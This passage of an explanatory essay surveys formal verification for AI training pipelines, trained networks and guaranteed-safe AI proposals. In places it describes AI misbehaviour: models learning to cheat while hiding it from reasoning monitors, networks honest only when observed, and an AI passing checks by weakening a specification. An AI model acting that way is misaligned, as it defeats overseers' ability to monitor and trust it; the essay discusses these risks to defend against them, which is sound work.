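Proving the compiler correct would have required deciding what the source program means. XLA has an option, on by default, that permits extra precision, and Anthropic concluded that the mismatch was its expected effect. If the language's definition allows either precision for each operation, the compiler was correct and the error was in Anthropic's code, which depended on its parts agreeing. The compiler was wrong if the definition requires 16 bits throughout.

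The second cause is more clear-cut. The method was allowed to make mistakes about unlikely words, but never to lose the most likely one. A program could check this with a single pass over the probabilities. The check would also have to be compiled, and if the same faulty compiler were used, the check might not work either.

Specialised tools can already prove some properties of kernels. Lu and colleagues mention GPUVerify and GKLEE, which analyse programs for graphics chips. But a chain of proof like seL4's, from a training program down to the instructions on each chip, would also have to cover the compiler and the communication libraries.

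### Monitoring a run without a proof

Programs can also check for errors during training. *torchtest2* (2026) describes TrainCheck, a tool by Jiang and colleagues (2025) that records pipelines known to work and infers invariants from them. One invariant might be that all copies of a parameter on different chips stay equal. TrainCheck then tests whether a new run obeys the invariants. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step. Most of these errors came from distributed training, compilers and frameworks.

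TrainCheck observes the real program, including its rounding, kernels and hardware, so it can catch faults in components that TrainVerify assumes are correct. Developers also don't have to write a specification. But TrainCheck's invariants describe only what earlier pipelines did, so it won't flag a mistake they all share. It also can't guarantee that a step will be correct before it runs.

Simpler tests can run before training begins. An earlier tool, which *torchtest2* calls The Deep Checker, tests, among other things, whether the initial loss is close to its expected value and whether the network can learn a single batch of data. An untrained network choosing among ten equally likely categories should have a loss of about ln 10, or 2.3, so a very different number suggests a bug.

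These checks would probably miss the flipped reward. The copies of each parameter would stay equal and the network would still learn its batch, because the pipeline would correctly optimize for the wrong goal.

### Keeping a model's reasoning from its grader

Rules about which program may see which data are easier to prove than rules about numerical results, because rounding hardly affects data access. One such rule could prevent the *grader* from seeing the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The grader, often another language model, scores the model's work during training. Developers monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. If the grader penalises talk of cheating in the reasoning, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

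OpenAI published guidelines for safer training on September 29, 2026. One is that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines are a step towards *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe, though OpenAI admits that these are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

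The rule is a noninterference property, like the one for seL4's partitions, with the grader as the observer and the reasoning as the secret. Let x be the task, y the answer, and c and c′ any two pieces of reasoning. Then

for all x, y, c and c′: reward(x, c, y) = reward(x, c′, y)

For a fixed answer, changing the reasoning cannot change the reward. Suppose the task is to write a program that passes some tests. In one run, the model's reasoning works out a real solution, and in another it considers faking the results but decides against it. If both runs produce the same program, they must get the same reward. The grader can still punish cheating that appears in the program itself. If the grader makes random choices, the comparison must use the same random numbers for both runs.

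A proof of this property doesn't require any understanding of the grader, which may be a network with billions of parameters. If the pipeline gives the grader only x and y, its input is identical in both cases. The type system that protects secrets in HACL* suggests a way to enforce this: label the reasoning as secret, and let the grader's function accept only public text. The proof would still have to deal with several complications:

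- **Separating the reasoning from the answer:** If a program looks for a marker at the end of the reasoning and the marker is missing, it may send the entire text to the grader. The proof has to cover this program too.
- **Records of an agent's work:** An agent switches back and forth between reasoning and using tools, so a log of its actions may contain both.
- **Length penalties:** If long outputs lose points, the reward depends on the reasoning after all. Developers who want such a penalty would have to weaken the property so that the reward may depend on the length of c but on nothing else about it.

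OpenAI has accidentally broken this rule. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders had access to the reasoning (also called chain of thought, or CoT) in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. According to OpenAI, the affected models include GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini but not GPT-5.5. The company found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, a separate organisation that consulted OpenAI's staff, mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI still intends to keep graders away from the reasoning because it expects that enough training pressure on the reasoning would make monitoring less reliable.

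Proofs could prevent accidents like these if they covered every route by which text reaches a grader. OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. This too would be fairly easy to specify: no operation may change or delete a stored record. The recommendation not to reward unintended shortcuts is much harder to specify, because it depends on what the developers intended.

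Even with a complete proof of the grader rule, training would still put some pressure on the reasoning. When an answer earns a high reward, training typically makes the whole output more likely, including the reasoning that led to the answer. A model could therefore learn to reason in ways that are harder to monitor, if that reasoning tends to produce answers that earn high rewards.

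## Can a trained network be proved to meet a specification?

A training pipeline could meet every specification in the previous section and still produce a network that deceives its users. Let A be the training algorithm, D the dataset and r the seed that determines every random choice, so that A(D, r) is the learned network. Leaving rounding aside, a complete proof of the training code P would establish that

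for all D and r, P(D, r) = A(D, r)

For alignment, we need to prove a different statement, that the particular network A(D, r) has some property φ, such as never helping a user build a weapon. The first statement doesn't imply the second. Suppose D records which of two answers people preferred, and D′ is the same dataset with every preference reversed. The proof covers both datasets, and training correctly on D′ produces a network that favours the answers people rejected. Any theorem that concludes that the network has φ therefore needs an assumption about the data as well as a proof about the code.

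CompCert's theorem doesn't have this gap, because a compiler's input determines what its output should do. A source program fixes the permitted behaviour for every input, including inputs nobody has tried, while a dataset fixes it only for the examples it contains. Suppose the examples pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6. Both of these functions fit perfectly:

f(x) = 2x and g(x) = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

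At x = 4, f gives 8 and g gives 14, and a correct training algorithm could return either function. Similarly, a network that is always honest and one that is honest only when someone is likely to check could give identical answers throughout training.

### Theorems about learning

A *generalisation bound* is an upper limit on how often a learned function will be wrong on new inputs. For a very simple learner, the bound can follow directly from the code. In an example from *Outcome Logic* (2023), a program estimates an unknown threshold t between 0 and 1. It draws random numbers, finds out whether each one is at most t, and keeps the largest that is, h. The error is t − h, because the program gives the wrong answer for numbers between h and t.

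The error exceeds ε only if every draw misses the interval from t − ε to t. The probability that all N draws miss it is (1 − ε)^N. With 100 draws, the chance of an error above 1% is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it takes 230 draws to bring that chance below 10%. This proof connects a training program to the quality of what it learns, but it relies on knowing in advance that the right answer is a threshold. Nobody has a comparable fact about human preferences.

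Another theorem requires no knowledge of how the network came about. Developers set aside n examples, train the network without them, and then measure its error on them. Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(true error − measured error ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

With 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is 1% when t is about 0.015. So if a network gets 2% of the held-out examples wrong, its true error is at most about 3.5%, with 99% confidence. The theorem holds even if the training code has many bugs, as long as the held-out examples never influenced training. A proof about the code could show that they didn't, which is a noninterference property.

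Bagnall and Stewart (2019) brought guarantees of this kind into Rocq with a system called MLCert. Others have since produced machine-checked proofs of related results. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019) covers classifiers that compare one number with a threshold, and *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) covers a more general bound. Such proofs rule out mistakes in the mathematics, but they can't show whether the assumptions hold for a particular network and its users.

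A simple bound based on the error on the training data, rather than on held-out examples, has to cover every network that training could have returned, because the choice of network depended on that data. With a million 16-bit parameters, there are 2^16,000,000 possible networks. The margin for 10,000 examples then grows from 1.5 percentage points to about 2,350, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

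Better bounds use facts about the training algorithm. An algorithm is *stable* if replacing one training example barely changes the result. For example, replacing one of a thousand numbers between 0 and 1 changes their average by at most 0.001. If no single example matters much, the network should do about as well on a new example as on one it trained on. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2026) treats stability as a specification and uses verification methods to bound it for a given model, algorithm and dataset. Stability on one dataset isn't enough to bound the error on new data, so the paper introduces an inequality to connect the two. It reports bounds orders of magnitude tighter than those of other sound computational methods. The largest experiments involved fine-tuning a *classification head*, a small component that sorts inputs into categories, on top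 of a modern language model, which is still far from a bound for the language model itself.

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) takes the more modest approach of certifying a number computed from the finished model. Smaller values count as stronger evidence that the model generalises. The certificate proves that the number is correct, but the link between the number and the true error remains empirical.

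Even a tight bound applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the examples. Suppose the network with a 2% error classifies requests as safe or dangerous. After its release, a tenth of requests come in a language it handles badly, and it gets half of those wrong. Its overall error is now 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%, well above the 3.5% bound. The error can be higher still when an attacker chooses inputs to make the network fail. The bound also assumes that test inputs represent ordinary use, which is false if the network behaves differently when it detects a test.

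Averages are also poorly suited to assessing rare disasters. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 examples, we can say with 99% confidence that its true failure rate is below 0.046%, using a tighter bound than Hoeffding's. At a million conversations a day, that allows up to 460 failures daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 4.6 million tests without a failure.

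### Checking one network at a time

Developers can check a trained network without proving the training process correct, much as CompCert uses a proved checker to examine each register allocation. Once trained, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so a tool can try to prove that a property holds for every input in some range.

Many networks are built from additions, multiplications and a function called relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Take this tiny network, with both inputs between 0 and 1:

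y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. Three methods give different results:

- **Intervals:** Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each relu lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This is true but too weak to prove the specification.
- **Case splitting:** If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second relu is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. The other case is the same with the inputs swapped. So the true maximum is 1, and the specification holds.
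- **Linear bounds:** For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1, because the inputs cancel.

Intervals fail here because they don't account for the constraint that the two differences can't both be large. Linear bounds include that constraint, but in bigger networks they usually overestimate too. Case splitting always works in principle, but each ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

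Leading tools combine the last two methods. They compute linear bounds first, split a case only where the bounds are too loose, and discard any case as soon as its bounds prove the property. This often avoids most of the cases. But *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) describes the problem as NP-complete, and no known method is fast for every network.

An annual competition compares these tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the results for seven tools on networks that included these:

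| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone remains stable |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rephrasing a sentence doesn't change its category |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of flight situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range doesn't change the label |
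| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing selected pixels doesn't change the label |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. It has won every year since 2021. Verifiers have become faster. Problems about the collision-avoidance networks originally took from seconds to days, and the competition now allows 116 seconds for each. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) schedules the next competition for July 2026.

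VGGNet-16 is large, but some of its verification problems change only a single pixel and so cover a very small set of inputs. DeepSeek-V3, whose training plan TrainVerify checked, has nearly 5,000 times as many parameters. The vision transformers use the same basic design as language models, but their developers cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible. The reduced models label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

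### What the specifications leave out

The properties in the table are also much weaker than alignment. A proof that small changes to an image never change its label doesn't show that the label is right. Robustness compares the network's outputs with each other, so specifying it doesn't require a definition of a stop sign.

The sentence classifiers come closest to a question about AI behaviour. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which is treated as a point in space. The competition's designers rephrase a sentence in several ways and draw a box around the resulting points, and the tool must prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the model that produces the numbers. The box could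 also miss new ways of asking the question and include sentences that mean something else.

Control systems offer better specifications. Suppose a drone's controller should always return it to level flight. Engineers look for a function V that is zero in level flight, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. If each step halves the tilt x, then V = x² works, because V falls to a quarter of its previous value. V is called a *Lyapunov function*, and it is used much like the falling number in CompCert's proof about endless loops. Training can produce both the controller and V, and a verifier then checks that V falls throughout a region. The check doesn't rely on trusting the training, and the property covers the drone's behavior over time.

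But in this benchmark, the drone is itself a small network trained to imitate the physics of a drone moving in two dimensions. The proof is about this simulated drone, and a real one could behave differently in a gust of wind.

### Rounding and bugs in the verifiers

Floating-point rounding can also make a proved property fail when the network runs. Suppose a tool proves over the real numbers that a network's output is always below 1, and the true maximum is 0.99999999. In 32-bit arithmetic, that number rounds to 1, so the property fails on the chip. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another because of rounding. They therefore scored the competition twice, once allowing a tolerance of one millionth, and two tools swapped places in the ranking.

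In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers makes a proof's conclusions irrelevant. That seems too strong for small networks. If a proof shows that the output stays below 0.9 in real arithmetic, and rounding can add at most 0.001, the computed output stays below 1. At least one tool in the competition, PyRAT, accounts for rounding in its bounds. For a network with billions of 16-bit parameters, the possible rounding error could be larger than any margin the proof leaves. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that models of that size are far beyond what current tools can verify, whatever arithmetic the tools use, and this objection is harder to answer.

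The verifiers can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. It also includes a set of problems in which every property is false, so any claimed proof reveals a bug. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for counterexamples by sampling and reports that a property holds when the samples give strong enough evidence that none exist. Its developer acknowledges that this isn't a sound proof. A company that relies on a "verified" network would need to know whether the result came from a sound proof or from sampling.

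### Turning an explanation into a proof

Case splitting treats a network as a large set of arithmetic operations. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what algorithm the network has learned, and knowing the algorithm could shorten a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tested this idea on small transformers trained to return the largest of several numbers.

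Suppose such a network reads four numbers from 0 to 63. The simplest way to prove its accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ possible inputs, almost 17 million. Suppose researchers then find that it works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. They could instead check that each number gets more attention than any smaller one, which involves about 2,000 pairs, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. To complete the proof, they would also have to bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out.

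The result is a lower bound on accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the network's parameters and an explanation, and returns a bound that holds in the worst case. The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation only makes the bound weaker or the proof longer, so the method can also be used to grade explanations. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding leads to shorter proofs.

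The main obstacle was the network behaviour that no explanation accounted for. Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.8 points, and ten unexplained effects could each shift the scores by up to 0.1. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.3. But a proof has to allow for all ten shifting the scores the wrong way, by a total of 1.0, which would reverse the lead. These errors compound as they pass through the network. Gross and colleagues suggest that it may be necessary to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour, which would not be a proof in the sense that seL4's is.

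Their models had a single layer and lacked components that nearly all language models have. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have continued this line of work, according to *Evaluating Explanations*. Scaling it up would require an explanation of almost everything a large model does and a specification to prove from that explanation. The specification is obvious when the task is finding the largest number.

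The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to extract its algorithm as Python code, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. Developers could then run the proved program and discard the network. Tegmark acknowledges that this is a toy example. It shows that training can discover a program that people then verify, but the method works only where a readable program can match the network's performance. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this will be possible for the tasks where machine learning is most useful.

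### Proving the system around the network

Another option is to leave the network itself unconstrained and prove that its output can't cause harm. Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda (2022), in *Generalization Analysis on Learning with a Concurrent Verifier*, study a simple version, in which a separate module checks each output and changes it if it breaks a rule. For example, a hospital could use a network to draw up work schedules and a checker to prevent any nurse from being scheduled in two places at once. The rule then holds however the network was trained. Nishino and colleagues also show that, for several common tasks, adding such a checker doesn't make typical error bounds worse.

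*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, applies this idea to powerful AI. The proposal has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** provides a proof that the system's output meets the specification, according to the world model.

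Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of any AI system above some level of risk to bear the burden of demonstrating that it is safe, as developers of other safety-critical systems already do.

Suppose an AI system controls the charging of a large battery that must stay below 50 degrees. The world model might include the rule that a charging current of c raises the temperature by between 0 and 2c degrees a minute. The battery is at 44 degrees, and the AI system proposes a current of 2. If the plan is to charge for one minute, the temperature could reach at most 44 + 4 = 48 degrees, so the verifier approves it. If the plan is to charge for two minutes, the temperature could reach 52 degrees, so the verifier rejects it, even though the battery might have warmed by only 3 degrees.

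The model in this example has to include everything that could really happen, but it doesn't have to predict the exact temperature. Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme based on the proposal, calls this a *sound overapproximation* in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. If a cooling fan fails and the battery warms by 3c degrees a minute, the model is no longer sound and the guarantee no longer holds. Ammann therefore recommends monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a trusted backup if observations stop matching the model.

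In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related proposal for hardware and infrastructure that would act only when given a proof of safety. In a comment on Ammann's article, Omohundro accepts that verifying a transformer directly is unlikely to be practical. He would instead place a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the world. The system would have to supply a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper would check it. Finding the proof might require great intelligence, but checking it would not, for the same reason that a small kernel can check proofs in Rocq.

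### Can the world be specified?

Critics object that this moves the difficulty from verifying the network to showing that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the effort studying specific threats directly. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson similarly points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no existing machine has a proof about its behaviour in the physical world. For instance, engineers used formal methods on the computer system that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved properties of the design, not that the rover would land safely.

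The argument is strongest for biology. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that machines that make DNA should not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed measurements of the body to start from.

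Omohundro answers that he never meant to have a machine work out which DNA is harmless. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This specification is much more realistic because it only requires comparing one string of letters with another. However, the board would still have to judge which sequences are harmless, and the proof couldn't reveal a mistake in its list. The list would also block harmless new sequences until the board had reviewed them, which would be a serious drawback for researchers.

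His reply reflects a broader argument that engineers can design things to fit simple models instead of verifying the world as they find it. Chip makers do this when they follow rules that keep circuits predictable, and seL4's developers did something similar when they wrote their kernel with the proof in mind. The strategy is plausible for a battery or a DNA machine, but less useful for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers.

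Dickson also reads the proposal as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who works on the British programme, disputes this because the safety specification can allow a small probability of harm as long as the proof bounds it. This makes the proposal more reasonable, but the probability still comes from the world model, so a proved bound of one in a million won't prevent a disaster that happens in a way the model leaves out.

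Human psychology may be the most difficult case. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of it, or write a specification that forbids an AI system from exploiting people's weaknesses. A model that assumes any message might lead a person to do anything would be sound, but the verifier would then have to reject every message. A tighter model would need limits on how people respond to persuasion, and nobody knows how to establish them. Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful and sound models are feasible. He accuses the proposal's supporters of citing simple, closed domains when they discuss feasibility and general AI when they discuss importance.

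The word "harm" raises similar problems before any modelling begins. People disagree about what counts as misinformation, and Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. A verifier that reads only the text of an answer therefore can't determine whether the answer is acceptable.

Ammann argues that the approach deserves serious investment as one part of a larger effort, and that it already has useful applications in areas such as railways and aviation. Hatfield-Dodds called it "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because Dalrymple and colleagues had published the proposal less than a year earlier.

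### What became of the Safeguarded AI programme

The best-funded attempt at a demonstration is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

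Dalrymple dropped the machine-learning part of the programme in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that AI was improving faster than he had expected, so ordinary models would probably acquire the necessary skills without special funding. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

The programme has also changed its political aim, and now seeks to make society more resilient to attacks, starting with cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that events have disproved the hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available. Gatekeepers can't restrain openly available models, because anyone can download them and run them without a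 gatekeeper.

ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. The targets include code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the existing ones will run to their scheduled end. One existing project is building mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, after interviews with more than 80 people in the industry. ARIA also considers proposals for a few more projects each quarter, and the current round closes on October 31, 2026.

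ARIA's reasons do not include the original approach failing a technical test. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, has not shown that a world model can support a useful guarantee about a powerful AI system. Ammann still hopes to move on to power grids, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. She also lists the programme's dependence on alignment as unresolved. The programme doesn't require anyone to trust AI agents blindly, but how much they can help with specifications and proofs depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

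## Which verification practices could alignment teams adopt?

Projects such as seL4 and HACL* combine their proofs with engineering habits that other teams could adopt without the proofs. Their developers write down what the code must do, list the assumptions they rely on, keep critical parts small and rerun their checks when the code changes. They also guard the places where proved code meets unproved code, and compare one implementation with another. An AI team could do all of this for parts of its training pipeline, even without a way to verify the trained network.

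### Amazon's storage software

Amazon has used this partial approach on S3, its cloud storage service. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi et al., 2021) describes how the team checked ShardStore, the program that stores customers' data on disks. ShardStore had more than 40,000 lines of Rust, and engineers were constantly changing both the code and its specification. The team considered a full proof impractical and accepted weaker guarantees in return for methods that ordinary engineers could use.

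The specification consists of *reference models*, small programs that behave as the real system should. For example, ShardStore keeps its index in a complicated structure spread across a disk, but the model of the index is a simple table of keys and values. A tool runs the same random sequences of operations on both, which tests refinement but does not prove it. If a sequence stores a value under key 5, deletes it and then reads key 5, the model returns nothing. If ShardStore returns the old value, the tool reports a bug and shortens the sequence to make the cause easier to find.

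Other tools look for timing-dependent errors by running the steps of concurrent tasks in different orders. In one case, a background task had written part of the index to disk but hadn't yet recorded its location. A second task, which frees up disk space, found nothing pointing to the new data and discarded it. The first task then recorded the location of data that no longer existed. The tool caught the error before anyone had reviewed the code.

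The checks stopped 16 problems from reaching production, including two mistakes in the reference models. Two specialists worked on the checks full-time for nine months and a third joined for three, a total of 21 person-months for about 44,000 lines of code. Per line, that is roughly a fortieth of the effort seL4's proof took, although that figure excludes the time ShardStore's engineers later spent on upkeep. The models have only 450 lines, but together with the code that runs the checks, they are about 20% of the size of the program.

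The drawback is that the checks can miss bugs. Bornholt and colleagues describe one that the checks missed and a reviewer caught. Every test used a very large cache, so the random operations almost never reached the code that handles data missing from the cache. Once the team reduced the cache size, the tests found the bug automatically. The team knew of no missed bug that had reached customers, but they are Amazon engineers describing their own product.

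Amazon's 2025 survey of its methods, *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, describes a wider range of techniques but gives no overall count of bugs or hours. Amazon reserves full proofs for critical security boundaries, such as the code that controls who can access what. Elsewhere it mostly uses specifications to define the correct results for tests. The survey lists the steep learning curve as one of the main obstacles. Many engineers struggled with TLA+, a mathematical specification language, so Amazon also adopted P, which is closer to ordinary programming.

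### Writing a specification for the reward

The function that combines reward and penalty in a training pipeline would suit the same treatment. It is R = r − βk, where r is the estimated reward and βk is the penalty for drift. Flipped signs in this function caused Ziegler and colleagues' model to learn to write negative text.

Writing the specification before the code would force the team to settle how to measure the drift, k. A common measure for a single text is the logarithm of the probability that the trained model gives it, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Suppose there are only two possible texts:

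| Text | Original model | Trained model | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 |
| B | 50% | 40% | ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 |

The average of k over what the trained model writes is 0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22, or about 0.02. A programmer who assumes that drift can't be negative might replace −0.22 with 0. This would raise the average to about 0.11, making the penalty more than five times as strong as it should be. The program would still run normally, but the model would learn less than it should.

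A specification for the function might read:

- **Permitted inputs:** r is between −10 and 10, β is positive, and the penalty βk is between −100 and 100.
- **Reward:** If r rises and nothing else changes, R never falls. If r rises by at least 0.001, R rises.
- **Penalty:** If βk rises and nothing else changes, R never rises. If βk rises by at least 0.001, R falls.
- **Failures:** If grading fails or an input is out of range, the function returns no reward and the pipeline leaves the text out.

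A function that always returned 0 would pass if the specification omitted the second sentence about the reward and the second about the penalty. Specifying these properties also works better than repeating the formula, because someone who copied a wrong sign into the code could copy it into the specification too.

The rule about failures may prevent the most damage. If most answers to a hard task score about −2 and a grader that times out returns 0, training would favour answers that make the grader time out. Large training runs are also distributed systems, and *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* cites a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues in which 92% of catastrophic failures in distributed systems began with the mishandling of a nonfatal error.

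Writing these four rules should take hours or days, most of it spent working out what the research paper means. The rules would catch sign errors and badly handled failures, but they can't show that r measures what people really want.

### What the team still has to trust

A specification for one function leaves the rest of the pipeline outside the verification boundary. The team could publish a list like this one with its results:

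| Trusted part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Grader | Its scores don't match people's judgements |
| Code that calculates k | It compares the model with the wrong earlier version |
| Configuration | It sets β to 0.01 instead of 0.1 |
| Optimiser | It lowers R instead of raising it |
| Compiler, libraries and chips | The running code differs from the source |

A list like this takes little time to write, though somebody must update it whenever the pipeline changes. Each row suggests a test, though the list itself wouldn't catch bugs. It would also make it harder for the team to call its reward "verified" when nobody has seriously checked the grader.

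Keeping the function small makes every other practice easier. It should only calculate, which might take perhaps 20 lines, while other code reads settings and contacts the grader. Every training script should call this one function, because checking it won't catch errors in a script that uses its own copy. Replacing the copies could take more work than writing the function. One script might average over words and another over texts, and researchers may have tuned their experiments to suit the method their script uses.

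### Checks on every change

The team could turn the specification into random tests, much as Amazon did. A program picks values for r, β and k, raises one of them, and checks that R moves in the right direction. Thousands of these tests should finish in about a second. After someone reorganises the code, the program can also compare the new version's results with the old version's.

A slower test would cover more of the pipeline by training a tiny model on one comparison and checking that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other. This would catch an optimiser that updates the model in the wrong direction, which no test of the reward function can detect. Some changes will have to wait for this test, and the checks protect the pipeline only if a failure blocks the change.

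The team could go further and prove the rules. For the reward rule, let p be the penalty after rounding, which is the same in both cases. If r ≤ r′, then r − p ≤ r′ − p. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the computed rewards are in the right order. Within the permitted inputs, R stays between −110 and 110, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are less than 0.00001 apart, so rounding cannot cancel a rise of 0.001.

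The proof would fail if somebody later switched the function to bfloat16. Scores of 9.00 and 9.02 would both round to 9, so the difference between the two answers would be lost in training.

The proof adds little to good tests when the function is only 20 lines of arithmetic. It becomes more useful if the function gains a dozen optional terms, which researchers can combine in 4,096 ways. Tests that always use the default settings could miss an error in the combination that a real run uses, just as Amazon's tests missed the bug behind the large cache.

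### Guards and logs

The specification promises nothing about inputs outside the permitted range, and unverified code supplies those inputs. A guard can check them as the program runs, but even a guard is easy to get wrong:

`if r < -10 or r > 10: reject(r)`

Floating-point arithmetic has a special value called NaN, "not a number", which results from calculations such as 0/0. Comparing NaN with any number in this way gives "false", so the guard lets it through. One NaN turns the average reward of a whole batch into NaN, and the next update can then ruin every parameter. Reversing the condition fixes this:

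`if not (-10 <= r <= 10): reject(r)`

The comparison takes almost no time relative to running a large network. Deciding what to do about rejected texts takes more work. If the grader fails mostly on long answers, leaving them out will gradually change what the model learns. The pipeline should therefore count rejections and stop when there are too many.

Teams can also check logs. In 2023, Amazon built PObserve, a tool that compares a running system's logs with the behaviour its specification allows. A training team could record r, β, k and R for every text and have a separate program recalculate R. This would reveal a script that was still using an old copy of the function, which a test of the current copy would miss. The check finds the error only after some updates, so the team also needs saved versions of the model to return to.

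### A second implementation

Amazon developed two versions of Cedar, its language for access rules. The team proved security properties of a version written in the verification language Dafny. Customers use a faster version written in Rust, which the team tests against the Dafny version. Amazon's engineers also tested a database that splits its data among many machines by generating large numbers of random queries and comparing its answers with those of the ordinary version.

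Training teams could check calculations that they spread over many chips, such as the loss, against a slow, plain version that runs on one processor. Both versions would run on the same tiny model, and their results should match within a rounding tolerance. The comparison would catch missing exchanges between chips, double-counted examples and many padding mistakes.

Comparing the fast code with a plain version would miss any error that both share. Two programmers who read the same ambiguous paper may make the same wrong assumption, and the risk is probably greater if the same AI model writes both programs. Having one person write the plain version from the specification, without seeing the fast code, would help.

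A team also has to keep the second version up to date. Amazon solved this by having engineers use its reference models as stand-ins for real components in their unit tests, so a model that falls behind the code breaks the build.

### Can checks keep up with the code?

One objection is that training code changes too quickly for proofs to keep up. Researchers may try several reward formulas in a week, and AI systems now write much of the code. Repairing seL4's proofs after one small feature was added took a person-year, and few research teams would wait that long.

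Experience with ShardStore suggests that less demanding checks can keep up with frequent code changes. Its engineers released changes continuously, yet they took over most of the work on the models and checks, although none of them had experience with formal methods. A third of the engineers had written models or checks, according to slides for a talk on the project, *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key value Storage Node*. Bornholt and colleagues credit the engineers' involvement partly to writing the models in Rust, after first using specialised languages. They also concentrated on components whose interfaces had become stable.

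A training team could similarly focus its proofs on properties that are unlikely to change. Its reward formula may change weekly, but the rule that a preferred answer earns a higher reward should last for years. Proofs about experimental code are probably a waste of time until the experiment becomes part of the standard pipeline.

There is more reason to use automatic checks when AI writes the code, because people can't read all of it carefully. A team could let AI systems edit the code and proofs but require a person to approve every change to the specification. Otherwise, an AI system could pass a check by weakening the specification. Human approval is realistic if the specification is as short as Amazon's, which is 450 lines.

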